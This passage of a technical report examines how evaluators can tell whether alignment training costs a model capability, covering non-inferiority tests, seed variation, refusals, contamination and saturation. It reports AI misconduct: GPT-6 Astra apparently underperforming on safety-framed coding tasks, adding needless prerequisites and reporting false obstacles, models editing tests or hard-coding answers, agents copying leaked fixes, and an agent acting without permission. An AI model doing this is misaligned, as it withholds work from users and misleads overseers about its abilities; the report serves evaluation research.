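| HumanEval | −3.7 | 0.67 | −14.4 to +7.1 |

The MMLU result is good evidence that the term did little harm to general knowledge, since a loss of more than about one point is unlikely. The coding results are much weaker evidence, and they don't justify saying that coding ability was preserved. The model solved 68 HumanEval problems instead of 74, which could easily be chance, but the interval also allows for a loss of 14 points.

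The published HumanEval standard error matches the formula for independent scores, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise. If the drop of six problems consisted of 14 lost and 8 gained, the standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 5.5. The comparison also leaves out any damage from the original unlearning method, because both models received it.

### Non-inferiority tests

To show that a model has kept its ability, evaluators need a test designed for that purpose, such as a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and conclude that the model has kept its ability only if the data make a loss that large unlikely. An ordinary test assumes no change and looks for evidence of a loss. Because a non-inferiority test instead assumes a loss at least as large as the margin, a small, noisy benchmark makes it harder to pass.

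For a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed change. In the earlier example, −2 − 1.645 × 2.2 is about −5.6 points. The model would fail with a margin of 5 points and pass with a margin of 6, so evaluators need to set the margin before they see the result.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items. If d is the share of items whose outcome changes and m is the margin,

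n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test. The 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that a model with no true loss would pass 80% of the time. With 10% of items changing and a margin of 2 points,

n = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,546

Singh presents this as the formula for an equivalence test, which must rule out both a loss and a gain of more than 2 points. That test would have only about 60% power with 1,546 items and would need about 2,140 items for 80%. The formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which is enough for measuring capability retention because only a loss needs to be ruled out.

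Rearranging the formula gives the smallest margin a benchmark can support. The table is again based on the assumptions that 10% of outcomes change and that there is no true loss.

| Test set | Items | Smallest margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.1 |
| GSM8K or IFEval sample in the automated-researcher gate | 200 | 5.6 |
| Full GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 2.2 |
| Full MMLU test set | 14,042 | 0.7 |

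With the same 200 items, a paired non-inferiority test could therefore use a margin about half the size of the largest losses that the gate in the automated-researcher study missed. But if the true loss were 1 point, showing that it was below 2 points would take about 6,200 items. The test also needs more items when training changes more outcomes. In the study by Harmon and colleagues, instruction tuning changed about 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, a rate that would raise the requirement from 1,546 items to about 3,400.

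*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) used SFT to shorten models' written reasoning, then tested whether accuracy had stayed within 2 points in 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Three passed and one clearly failed, losing 3.3 points on MATH-500. The other eleven were inconclusive, mostly because the benchmarks were small. AIME, for example, has only 30 problems. A report based on ordinary significance tests could have described most of those eleven as "no significant difference".

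Choosing a margin means judging how much loss matters, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but *NOLLI* calls their scores practically equivalent because the gaps were at most 4.8 points. That margin may suit a check on whether two versions of a puzzle are about equally hard, but it would be too wide for a developer whose customers would notice a five-point loss in coding.

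Few developers state a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None of the claims came with a margin set in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks behind it. All 16 concern compression, but the studies of alignment training rarely set a margin either. Domingues and colleagues' five-point rule is close to a margin, but it applies to the observed average and does not allow for sampling error.

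### Testing several benchmarks

Each added benchmark raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model has not changed and the benchmarks are independent, testing each at the 5% level will flag at least one loss 14% of the time with three benchmarks and 40% of the time with ten. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would use 0.5%. This limits false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect.

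When a model must pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark, adding benchmarks makes an undamaged model more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing three and an 11% chance of passing ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 3,300 items per benchmark in the earlier example, instead of 1,546. The threshold needs no correction for the number of benchmarks, because adding more does not make it easier for a damaged model to pass.

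Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine tests for a loss:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks. It works best when the damage is widespread, but large benchmarks dominate the result.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and checks how often chance would produce a result that strong somewhere in the suite. It works best when the damage is confined to one area.
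- Fisher's method combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks and falls between the other two.

Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. The false-alarm rate could then reach 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. In the automated-researcher study, most of the damage was to instruction following, so a pooled test could have diluted it with the steady MMLU and GSM8K scores. The max-drop test would suit that pattern better. Evaluators can run these tests with the script that Kübler and colleagues provide for the widely used LM Evaluation Harness. The Python library *evalci* (2026) also covers paired comparisons, related items and multiple benchmarks.

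### Variation between training runs

All these calculations treat the trained model as fixed. Training the same model again with a different random seed changes the order of the data and some starting values, which can produce a different score. Adding test items does not reduce this variation.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the random seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 items. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect they had been attributing to their data or training recipe. Formatting may explain part of the gap, because 41% of answers in the low-scoring run lacked the requested final line, compared with 3% and 10% in the others.

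The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with that much variation, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 training runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. These run counts are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

Other training is much more stable. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across three seeds on its main medical benchmark, and Tang and Khanna found about 0.5 points on their overall unlearning score. Neither score measures general capability, so developers need to measure the variation in their own training on their own suite.

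Whether variation between seeds matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to release a particular checkpoint needs to know how good that checkpoint is, which a paired test on enough items can measure. A researcher who claims that a training recipe preserves capability is also predicting the results of future runs. If the paired standard error is 2.2 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the combined standard error for one run is √(2.2² + 1²), or 2.4 points. With the variation seen in the Greek experiment, it would be 4.9 points. OpenAI's comparison of models with and without alignment data used one run of each kind, so its results are better evidence about those two models than about the recipe.

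Retraining a large model with several seeds is often too expensive. As a substitute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from how much scores vary among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This estimate could miss a failure like the low-scoring Greek run, since a run that goes wrong early may give steady but low scores at the end.

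## Whether a lower score means lost ability or changed behaviour

A paired test on enough items can show that a model scores lower after alignment training, but not why. The model may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill but begun to refuse, stop halfway, or write its answers in a form the scoring program can't read. Users get worse results in all of these cases, but a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which one applies.

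### Failures that leave the ability intact

These invented examples show four common changes in behaviour and ways to detect them.

| Change | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to fix a bug in a password checker because the request sounds like hacking | Count refusals apart from wrong answers, then reword the request |
| Hedging or stopping early | An agent has to move eight calendar events, moves three and asks whether to go on | Read the transcripts, then rerun with a simulated user who replies "yes, continue" |
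| Broken format | The model solves an equation but leaves out the final line that the scoring program needs | Rescore the saved answers with a looser rule, or show the format in the prompt |
| Need for a different prompt | An agent fails to chain two tool calls when it has only instructions | Add solved examples to the prompt |

Refusals are the easiest of these to measure. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 coding tasks before alignment training. Afterwards it solves 120, gets 56 wrong and refuses 24, so its score falls from 70% to 60%. If it used to solve 18 of the 24 tasks it now refuses, refusals account for 18 of the 20 lost tasks. Of the 176 tasks it still attempts, it solved 122 before training and 120 after. Evaluators need the model's earlier result on each task to calculate this, because the refused tasks may be easier or harder than the rest.

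Software around the model can also stop a task. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the extra security checks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may get a chance to review a flagged action, but a task that runs through the API (the interface for other programs) stops. A benchmark would normally record that as a failure, although the model might have finished the task. Testing the model with and without the safeguards shows whether they caused the failure. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for developers, received both the final version of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a "railfree" version.

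An agent may stop early because of restraint that its developers want. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 partly because the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks favours persistent agents, so evaluators have to read transcripts to see whether an agent stopped for a good reason.

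All these checks are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has. A small change to the prompt can be enough, as when Kulkarni and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a few solved examples.

Drawing more samples helps show when a model has kept an ability but become less reliable. If its success rate on a programming problem falls from 60% to 20%, it will still solve the problem at least once in 20 independent attempts about 99% of the time. The model can still solve the problem, but a user who asks only once is much less likely to get a correct solution than before.

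A stronger check is to retrain the model briefly on a few examples, perhaps fifty correct tool calls. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model to program, so a large recovery suggests that it already had the skill. But fifty could be enough to teach a simple format, so evaluators should also train a model that never had the skill on the same examples and see how much it gains. They should use the retrained copy only for diagnosis, because further training can undo the alignment, as late replay did with Qwen3-32B.

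Elicitation can more easily show that an ability remains than that it is gone. If no prompt restores the score, the evaluators may not have found the right one. They also need to put the same effort into prompting the model from before alignment training, because a better prompt may raise its score too.

### The same coding work described in two ways

Training can change which requests bring out a skill without removing the skill. OpenAI measured a clear case of this in GPT-6 Astra and published the results in a post on 4 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the post at length, and ITHome's Chinese news report, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, adds details.

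OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in August, when Astra was helping them with safety research. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

To test for a general pattern, the team built pairs of coding tasks from codebases with the same technical content. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work as AI safety research in one version and AI capabilities research in the other. Graders checked the work against a list of required items that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no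 gap.

The team then removed runs step by step to see what explained the difference.

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| No explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Counting only refusals would have explained one point of the six-point gap. The "stated decisions" and "doubts" come from the model's written reasoning, which the researchers could read. Runs in which Astra expressed ethical doubt accounted for most of the remaining gap, but this does not prove that doubt caused it. Removing those runs may also have removed the tasks that sounded most dangerous, and Astra may have done badly on them for some other reason.

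OpenAI cautions that it has not shown strategic intent. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its own release or obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, which fits well with the finding that the gap grew by half when the developer's instructions also told Astra to be careful.

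Training seems to have produced the gap, since the gap grew from close to zero at the start of Astra's RL stage to six points by the end. One automatic grader in that stage scored quiet underperformance somewhat higher than open refusal or full effort, but OpenAI has not established that this grader was the cause. When the team subtracted the weight change associated with one SFT dataset from the finished model, Astra completed more of the safety tasks and the gap disappeared.

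Subtracting the weight change would be weak evidence on its own that the skill had survived, because it could also restore a skill that the change had erased. The paired tasks are better evidence because the finished model could do more of the same technical work when the files had different names and comments. At least that much of the skill was therefore still there.

A coding suite with only ordinary tasks would have missed this problem, because it would have put Astra's score near the higher figure while a safety researcher with an equivalent task got the lower one. Since ability measured under one framing may not hold under another, evaluators can write some coding and tool-use items in several framings and run all of them before and after training. Framings close to the subject of the alignment training are the most likely to show a difference.

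### Points that a model never earned

A coding score can fall because the model's behaviour has improved. If a model used to pass some tasks by exploiting faulty tests or finding the official solution, and alignment training teaches it to stop, it will lose those points unless it can solve the tasks itself.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of cheating with coding problems whose tests had been altered to contradict the written description. The problems came from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench (a set of shorter programming problems). In one, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests unchanged, so a model could pass only by cheating.

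GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, 54% of those with two contradictory tests, and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test case and returned the required answer, or created an object that counted as equal to anything.

Cheating depended heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and report any flawed tests. The prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems. A model's cheating can therefore be mostly removed without reducing its honest performance. Letting models flag a task for human attention also reduced cheating, with GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks falling from 54% to 9%.

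Evaluators could test the model before and after alignment training on impossible tasks, which it can pass only by cheating. If the pass rate on these tasks falls along with the ordinary coding score, some of the lost points may have come from cheating. But the cheating rate does not translate directly into points on a normal benchmark, where the model can also pass tasks honestly.

*SWE-Bench Pro*, the only coding test in the small fixed sets discussed earlier, also has a serious leak, because many of its containers still held the project's later history, including the official fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant. Cursor had a model read the transcripts of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The audit found that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up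 the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access.

| Model | Standard SWE-Bench Pro | With history and web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest setting) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If alignment training stopped Composer 2.5 from looking up fixes and changed nothing else, its score would fall by about 21 points on the standard benchmark and almost not at all on the sealed one. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) defines this kind of distortion as the score with a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

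The audit also shows that looking up an answer doesn't prove that a model needed it. Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, found a similar pattern between successive models. They used language models to judge whether passing attempts were legitimate, and counted a violation only when a transcript showed how the agent had cheated, that it had done so intentionally, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. The judges found violations on 36 of 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49, and Fable 5 was judged to have cheated on 12 of those 13.

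Of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. The newer model therefore solved at least 20 of those 24 without a confirmed violation. OpenAI's models show a larger change. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 of the 104 tasks it passed, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of the same tasks without any.

These comparisons include only tasks that the older model had passed, so they can show losses but not gains. Luo and colleagues also do not attribute the difference to better alignment, because access to the project history and the internet may have differed between the test runs. Losing a shortcut had a much larger effect on a robot-modelling task, which three models had passed by downloading the original description. With the network blocked, they passed once in nine attempts.

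Changed behaviour can also raise a score without any gain in ability. At the AI company Poolside, the SWE-Bench Pro score of an RL run for the model Laguna M.1 jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the agent had learned to find the solution in the project history. A jump like that could hide a real loss of coding skill. For its published scores, Poolside removed the leaked history and had a judge look for such cheating, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

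Sealing known leaks and rerunning both checkpoints gives a cleaner comparison than correcting the scores afterwards. When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheats as failures penalises a model for tasks it might have solved honestly, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

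Another common safeguard is to hide the tests from the agents. Zhong and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks, since the agents could no longer use the tests to check honest work. Making the tests read-only restored that performance, but some methods of cheating still worked. Hidden tests also don't catch every cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 exploited a gap in one problem's test cases and passed both the visible and the hidden tests without a general solution.

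Elicitation can also restore points that a model didn't earn. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), explicit instructions about git, the tool that stores a project's history, raised the SWE-Bench Pro scores of all four Qwen models tested. Jain notes that telling models to keep working without stopping increased their attempts to cheat. That instruction is an obvious remedy for an agent that gives up early, so evaluators should fix the leaks that make cheating possible before they try it.

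### Confidence and variety

A model can also change in ways that pass@1 does not measure. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax should include calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, about 70% of them are correct.

They use expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch in each group:

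ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is always 90% confident and right half the time has an ECE of 0.40. The table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
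| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy moved by less than three points in each of these models, but calibration error rose at least sevenfold because confidence increased. On GPQA, average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. A business that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would then send almost none. The comparison covers everything done to the model between the base version and the released one, so alignment training in the narrow sense may have caused only part of the change.

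A poorly calibrated model may still give lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose its confidence rises from 40% to 90% on hard questions and from 80% to 99% on easy ones. The model still ranks the questions correctly, so a simple rescaling could restore useful probabilities. If its confidence is now 95% on every question, rescaling cannot help. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish between these cases, so evaluators should also check whether correct answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones.

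Hu and colleagues found that much of the calibration came back when they merged each model's weights from before and after alignment. In the simplest version,

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × aligned weights

with λ between 0 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, λ = 0.7 gave an accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the aligned one. The calibration error fell from 0.320 in the aligned model to 0.065. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12B and 27B Gemma models scored over four points higher than the aligned versions.

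Merging the aligned model with its base model needs no new training data, so the merged model cannot have learned anything new. This is useful to developers, but it does not prove that the aligned model had kept the ability, because half or more of what the merge adds back may come from the base weights. Merging can also undo some of the alignment, since toxicity rose as the weights moved towards the base model.

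Aligned models also tended to give less varied answers. Merging restored some of Gemma 3 12B's variety on NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several different useful answers to a prompt. For coding and mathematics, a loss of variety matters most to developers who generate many solutions and keep one that passes a test. Evaluators can detect that loss with pass@k, as Cobbe and colleagues did, and can also count how many different approaches the successful solutions use.

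### Which score should guide a decision

For a release decision, the score under normal conditions should matter most. If Astra half-finishes a customer's request without saying so, it doesn't help the customer that Astra could have done more had the request been described differently. A missing final line is also a real failure if the customer's software depends on it. An evaluator who dismisses every loss as "only formatting" or "only refusals" could approve a model that is worse in practice.

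The exception is a loss of points that the model had gained by cheating, either by finding a published fix or by writing code that only satisfies the tests. Finding published fixes doesn't help a user whose project has none, and code that only satisfies the tests would leave that user worse off. An evaluator who rejected a model for losing these points would be choosing the checkpoint that cheats more.

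The right fix depends more on why the score dropped than on how far it dropped. If a model refuses harmless security work, more programming data is unlikely to help. It needs alignment examples that show where help is appropriate, and evaluators then have to check that it still refuses harmful requests. If the model gets the answer format wrong, a clearer prompt or a few examples may be enough. If a skill stays missing after a serious attempt to elicit it, it is probably better to return to the earlier checkpoint and change the training recipe, for instance by mixing in earlier training data from the start.

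## Whether a stable score means stable ability

A model's score can stay almost the same after alignment training even if the model has lost some of the ability being tested, though developers usually take a stable score as evidence that the ability survived. One possible reason is that the model memorised the test items, or close copies of them, from its training data (contamination). The benchmark may also be so easy for the model that moderate damage doesn't lower the score (saturation). Later training may include practice on the benchmark's type of task while other skills decline. Developers may also try many training recipes and keep one that passed the test by luck (selection).

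### Contamination in coding and mathematics benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks from 12 public codebases, which many developers also use as training data. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only the ID number of one task, Gemini recited details of its wording and its official fix.

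*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how common such recall is from tests in which models saw only a task's ID and a few pieces of its description. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. Recalling which file needs a change is weaker evidence, because a model may simply have learned a famous project's code well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for code outside the benchmark.

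In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, which came out after both models, neither completed any. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Several studies of the alignment tax start from the instruction-tuned version of that model, and Joshi and colleagues used MATH to measure what it retained.

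Newer models may have similar problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The models may have done better on the original tasks because they had encountered them before, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Separating these explanations would require testing a model that had never encountered the originals.

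### Whether shared benchmarks still rank models

Contamination matters less if it raises every model's score by about the same amount. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) makes this argument with results from 47 public models on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. Xiao and Cheng ranked the models once on the original questions and once on paraphrases, which a model is less likely to have memorised. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

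They also checked that their method could find contamination. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after a correction for differences in difficulty. On GSM8K, one such model dropped 17 places when the ranking used paraphrases. In a simulation, contamination had to favour some models by about 16 points before the ranking changed much.

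Other evidence supports using shared benchmarks to rank models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on the rest, with a median error of about 3.9 points. In a separate test with some scores hidden, the method correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs that were at least five points apart.

These results are good evidence that benchmarks can be used to choose between models of clearly different strength. They are weaker evidence about retention, where the question is often whether one model lost two or three points. The smallest difference Xiao and Cheng's method could detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark, and their 47 models are mostly from 2023 and 2024. Xiao and Cheng also caution that RL can hide memorisation in reasoning models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of questions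 in an English benchmark moved a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. This reversed the order of some pairs of models even when the overall ranking held.

### Whether comparing two checkpoints cancels contamination

Two checkpoints of the same model share their pretraining data, so one might expect the effect of leaked answers to cancel. A simple model shows when it does. Let M be the share of items that a checkpoint answers from memory, and A its accuracy on the rest:

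score = M + (1 − M) × A

| Checkpoint | Answered from memory | Accuracy on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| After, with memory unchanged | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| After, with more answers recalled | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| After, with memorised answers lost but skill intact | 0% | 70% | 70% |

If training leaves the memorised answers untouched, they add no false gain or loss, but they shrink the measured loss, here from ten points to eight, because the model keeps getting those items right. If training lets the model recall more of the answers, the measured loss can disappear. If training erases them, the model appears to lose six points of skill that it never had.

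Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that a model's advantage from leaked test questions can disappear and then return with later training. They continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. They then trained both versions with SFT or GRPO on practice problems from the two benchmarks, excluding the test questions. Afterward, the contaminated models were usually more than two points ahead, and in one case about four.

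Comparing checkpoints before and after this training would therefore have overstated the contaminated models' progress. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 3.8 points between two equally good models, and the evidence comes mainly from the pattern across models. The contaminated models' advantage did not extend to similar uncontaminated benchmarks after SFT, but part of it did after GRPO, which suggests that the GRPO-trained models had also learned something useful from the leaked questions. Training on alignment data about honesty or refusals might help models recall fewer mathematics answers than training on practice problems did.

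The opposite can happen with heavier contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With about 100 copies, scores were near the maximum, but they collapsed when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. SFT on MATH's practice problems then made the official solutions less probable for models that had seen more than ten copies, but it usually made correct solutions to altered problems more probable. The models were forgetting memorised solutions while improving slightly on new problems, and a test on the original problems would show only a loss. These models were too small to solve the altered problems, so the improvement appeared only in the probabilities.

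Training without useful feedback can raise a model's score on a contaminated benchmark. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose. Llama's score did not rise under random rewards, and Qwen did not reliably improve on newly generated arithmetic problems. Part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, which had lowered its starting score.

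Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the cause inside a Qwen model trained with such rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more probable while the model got worse at predicting the text as a whole. The team could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting certain neurons. They also found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B. RL for alignment could conceivably make memorised answers easier to retrieve in the same way, and so offset the drop in score from a real loss of mathematical ability.

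The alignment data may contain test items, in which case only the later checkpoint has trained on them. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and HumanEval problems in a set of coding examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three copies of six benchmarks to the SFT data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced an average score of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar amount of clean data.

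### Damage that a saturated benchmark hides

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation among the best models. For retention, what matters is whether the benchmark is too easy for the particular model under test. The Rasch model, which Xiao and Cheng use to estimate ability, shows how much this matters. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The table shows what happens when θ falls by 1.

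| Starting θ − b | Success rate before | Success rate after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (very easy item) | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| −4 (very hard item) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

The same damage lowers the model's score by more than eight times as many points on items of suitable difficulty as on very easy ones, so a test of 200 very easy items could well fail to detect it.

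Developers respond to saturation by moving to harder benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 include neither MMLU nor MATH-500, though saturation may not be the only reason. The harder benchmarks can also approach saturation quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

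OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but retracted the recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict and rejected correct solutions. Others had tests that didn't check part of the requested feature, which was the most common fault human reviewers found, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark. A model that started leaving work unfinished after alignment training could still pass the tasks with incomplete tests.

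### Gains that stay within one type of task

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that post-training increasingly tunes models for the kinds of tasks found in popular benchmarks. If the training data includes such tasks, a benchmark score can hold steady or rise while related skills decline.

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether gains on SWE-bench carry over to other coding work. They built a suite from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The suite has three kinds of task:

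- writing a method (a function that belongs to a class) from its description
- completing a method from its first half
- finding and repairing a broken method, given the file and the error report

Each answer had to pass Django's own tests. The researchers also ran 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

They compared seven public checkpoints with the models each came from. Other teams had trained the checkpoints on SWE-bench-style trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent fixing reported bugs. The table shows changes in points, and the SWE-bench figures come from the original reports.

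| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
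| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in ten, and Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the gains did not transfer. But six of the seven checkpoints improved at writing methods, while six got worse at both completion and repair. The improvements in writing methods are small for a test of 359 items. The first four checkpoints in the table also share one starting model, so an unluckily low score for that model would make all four appear to improve.

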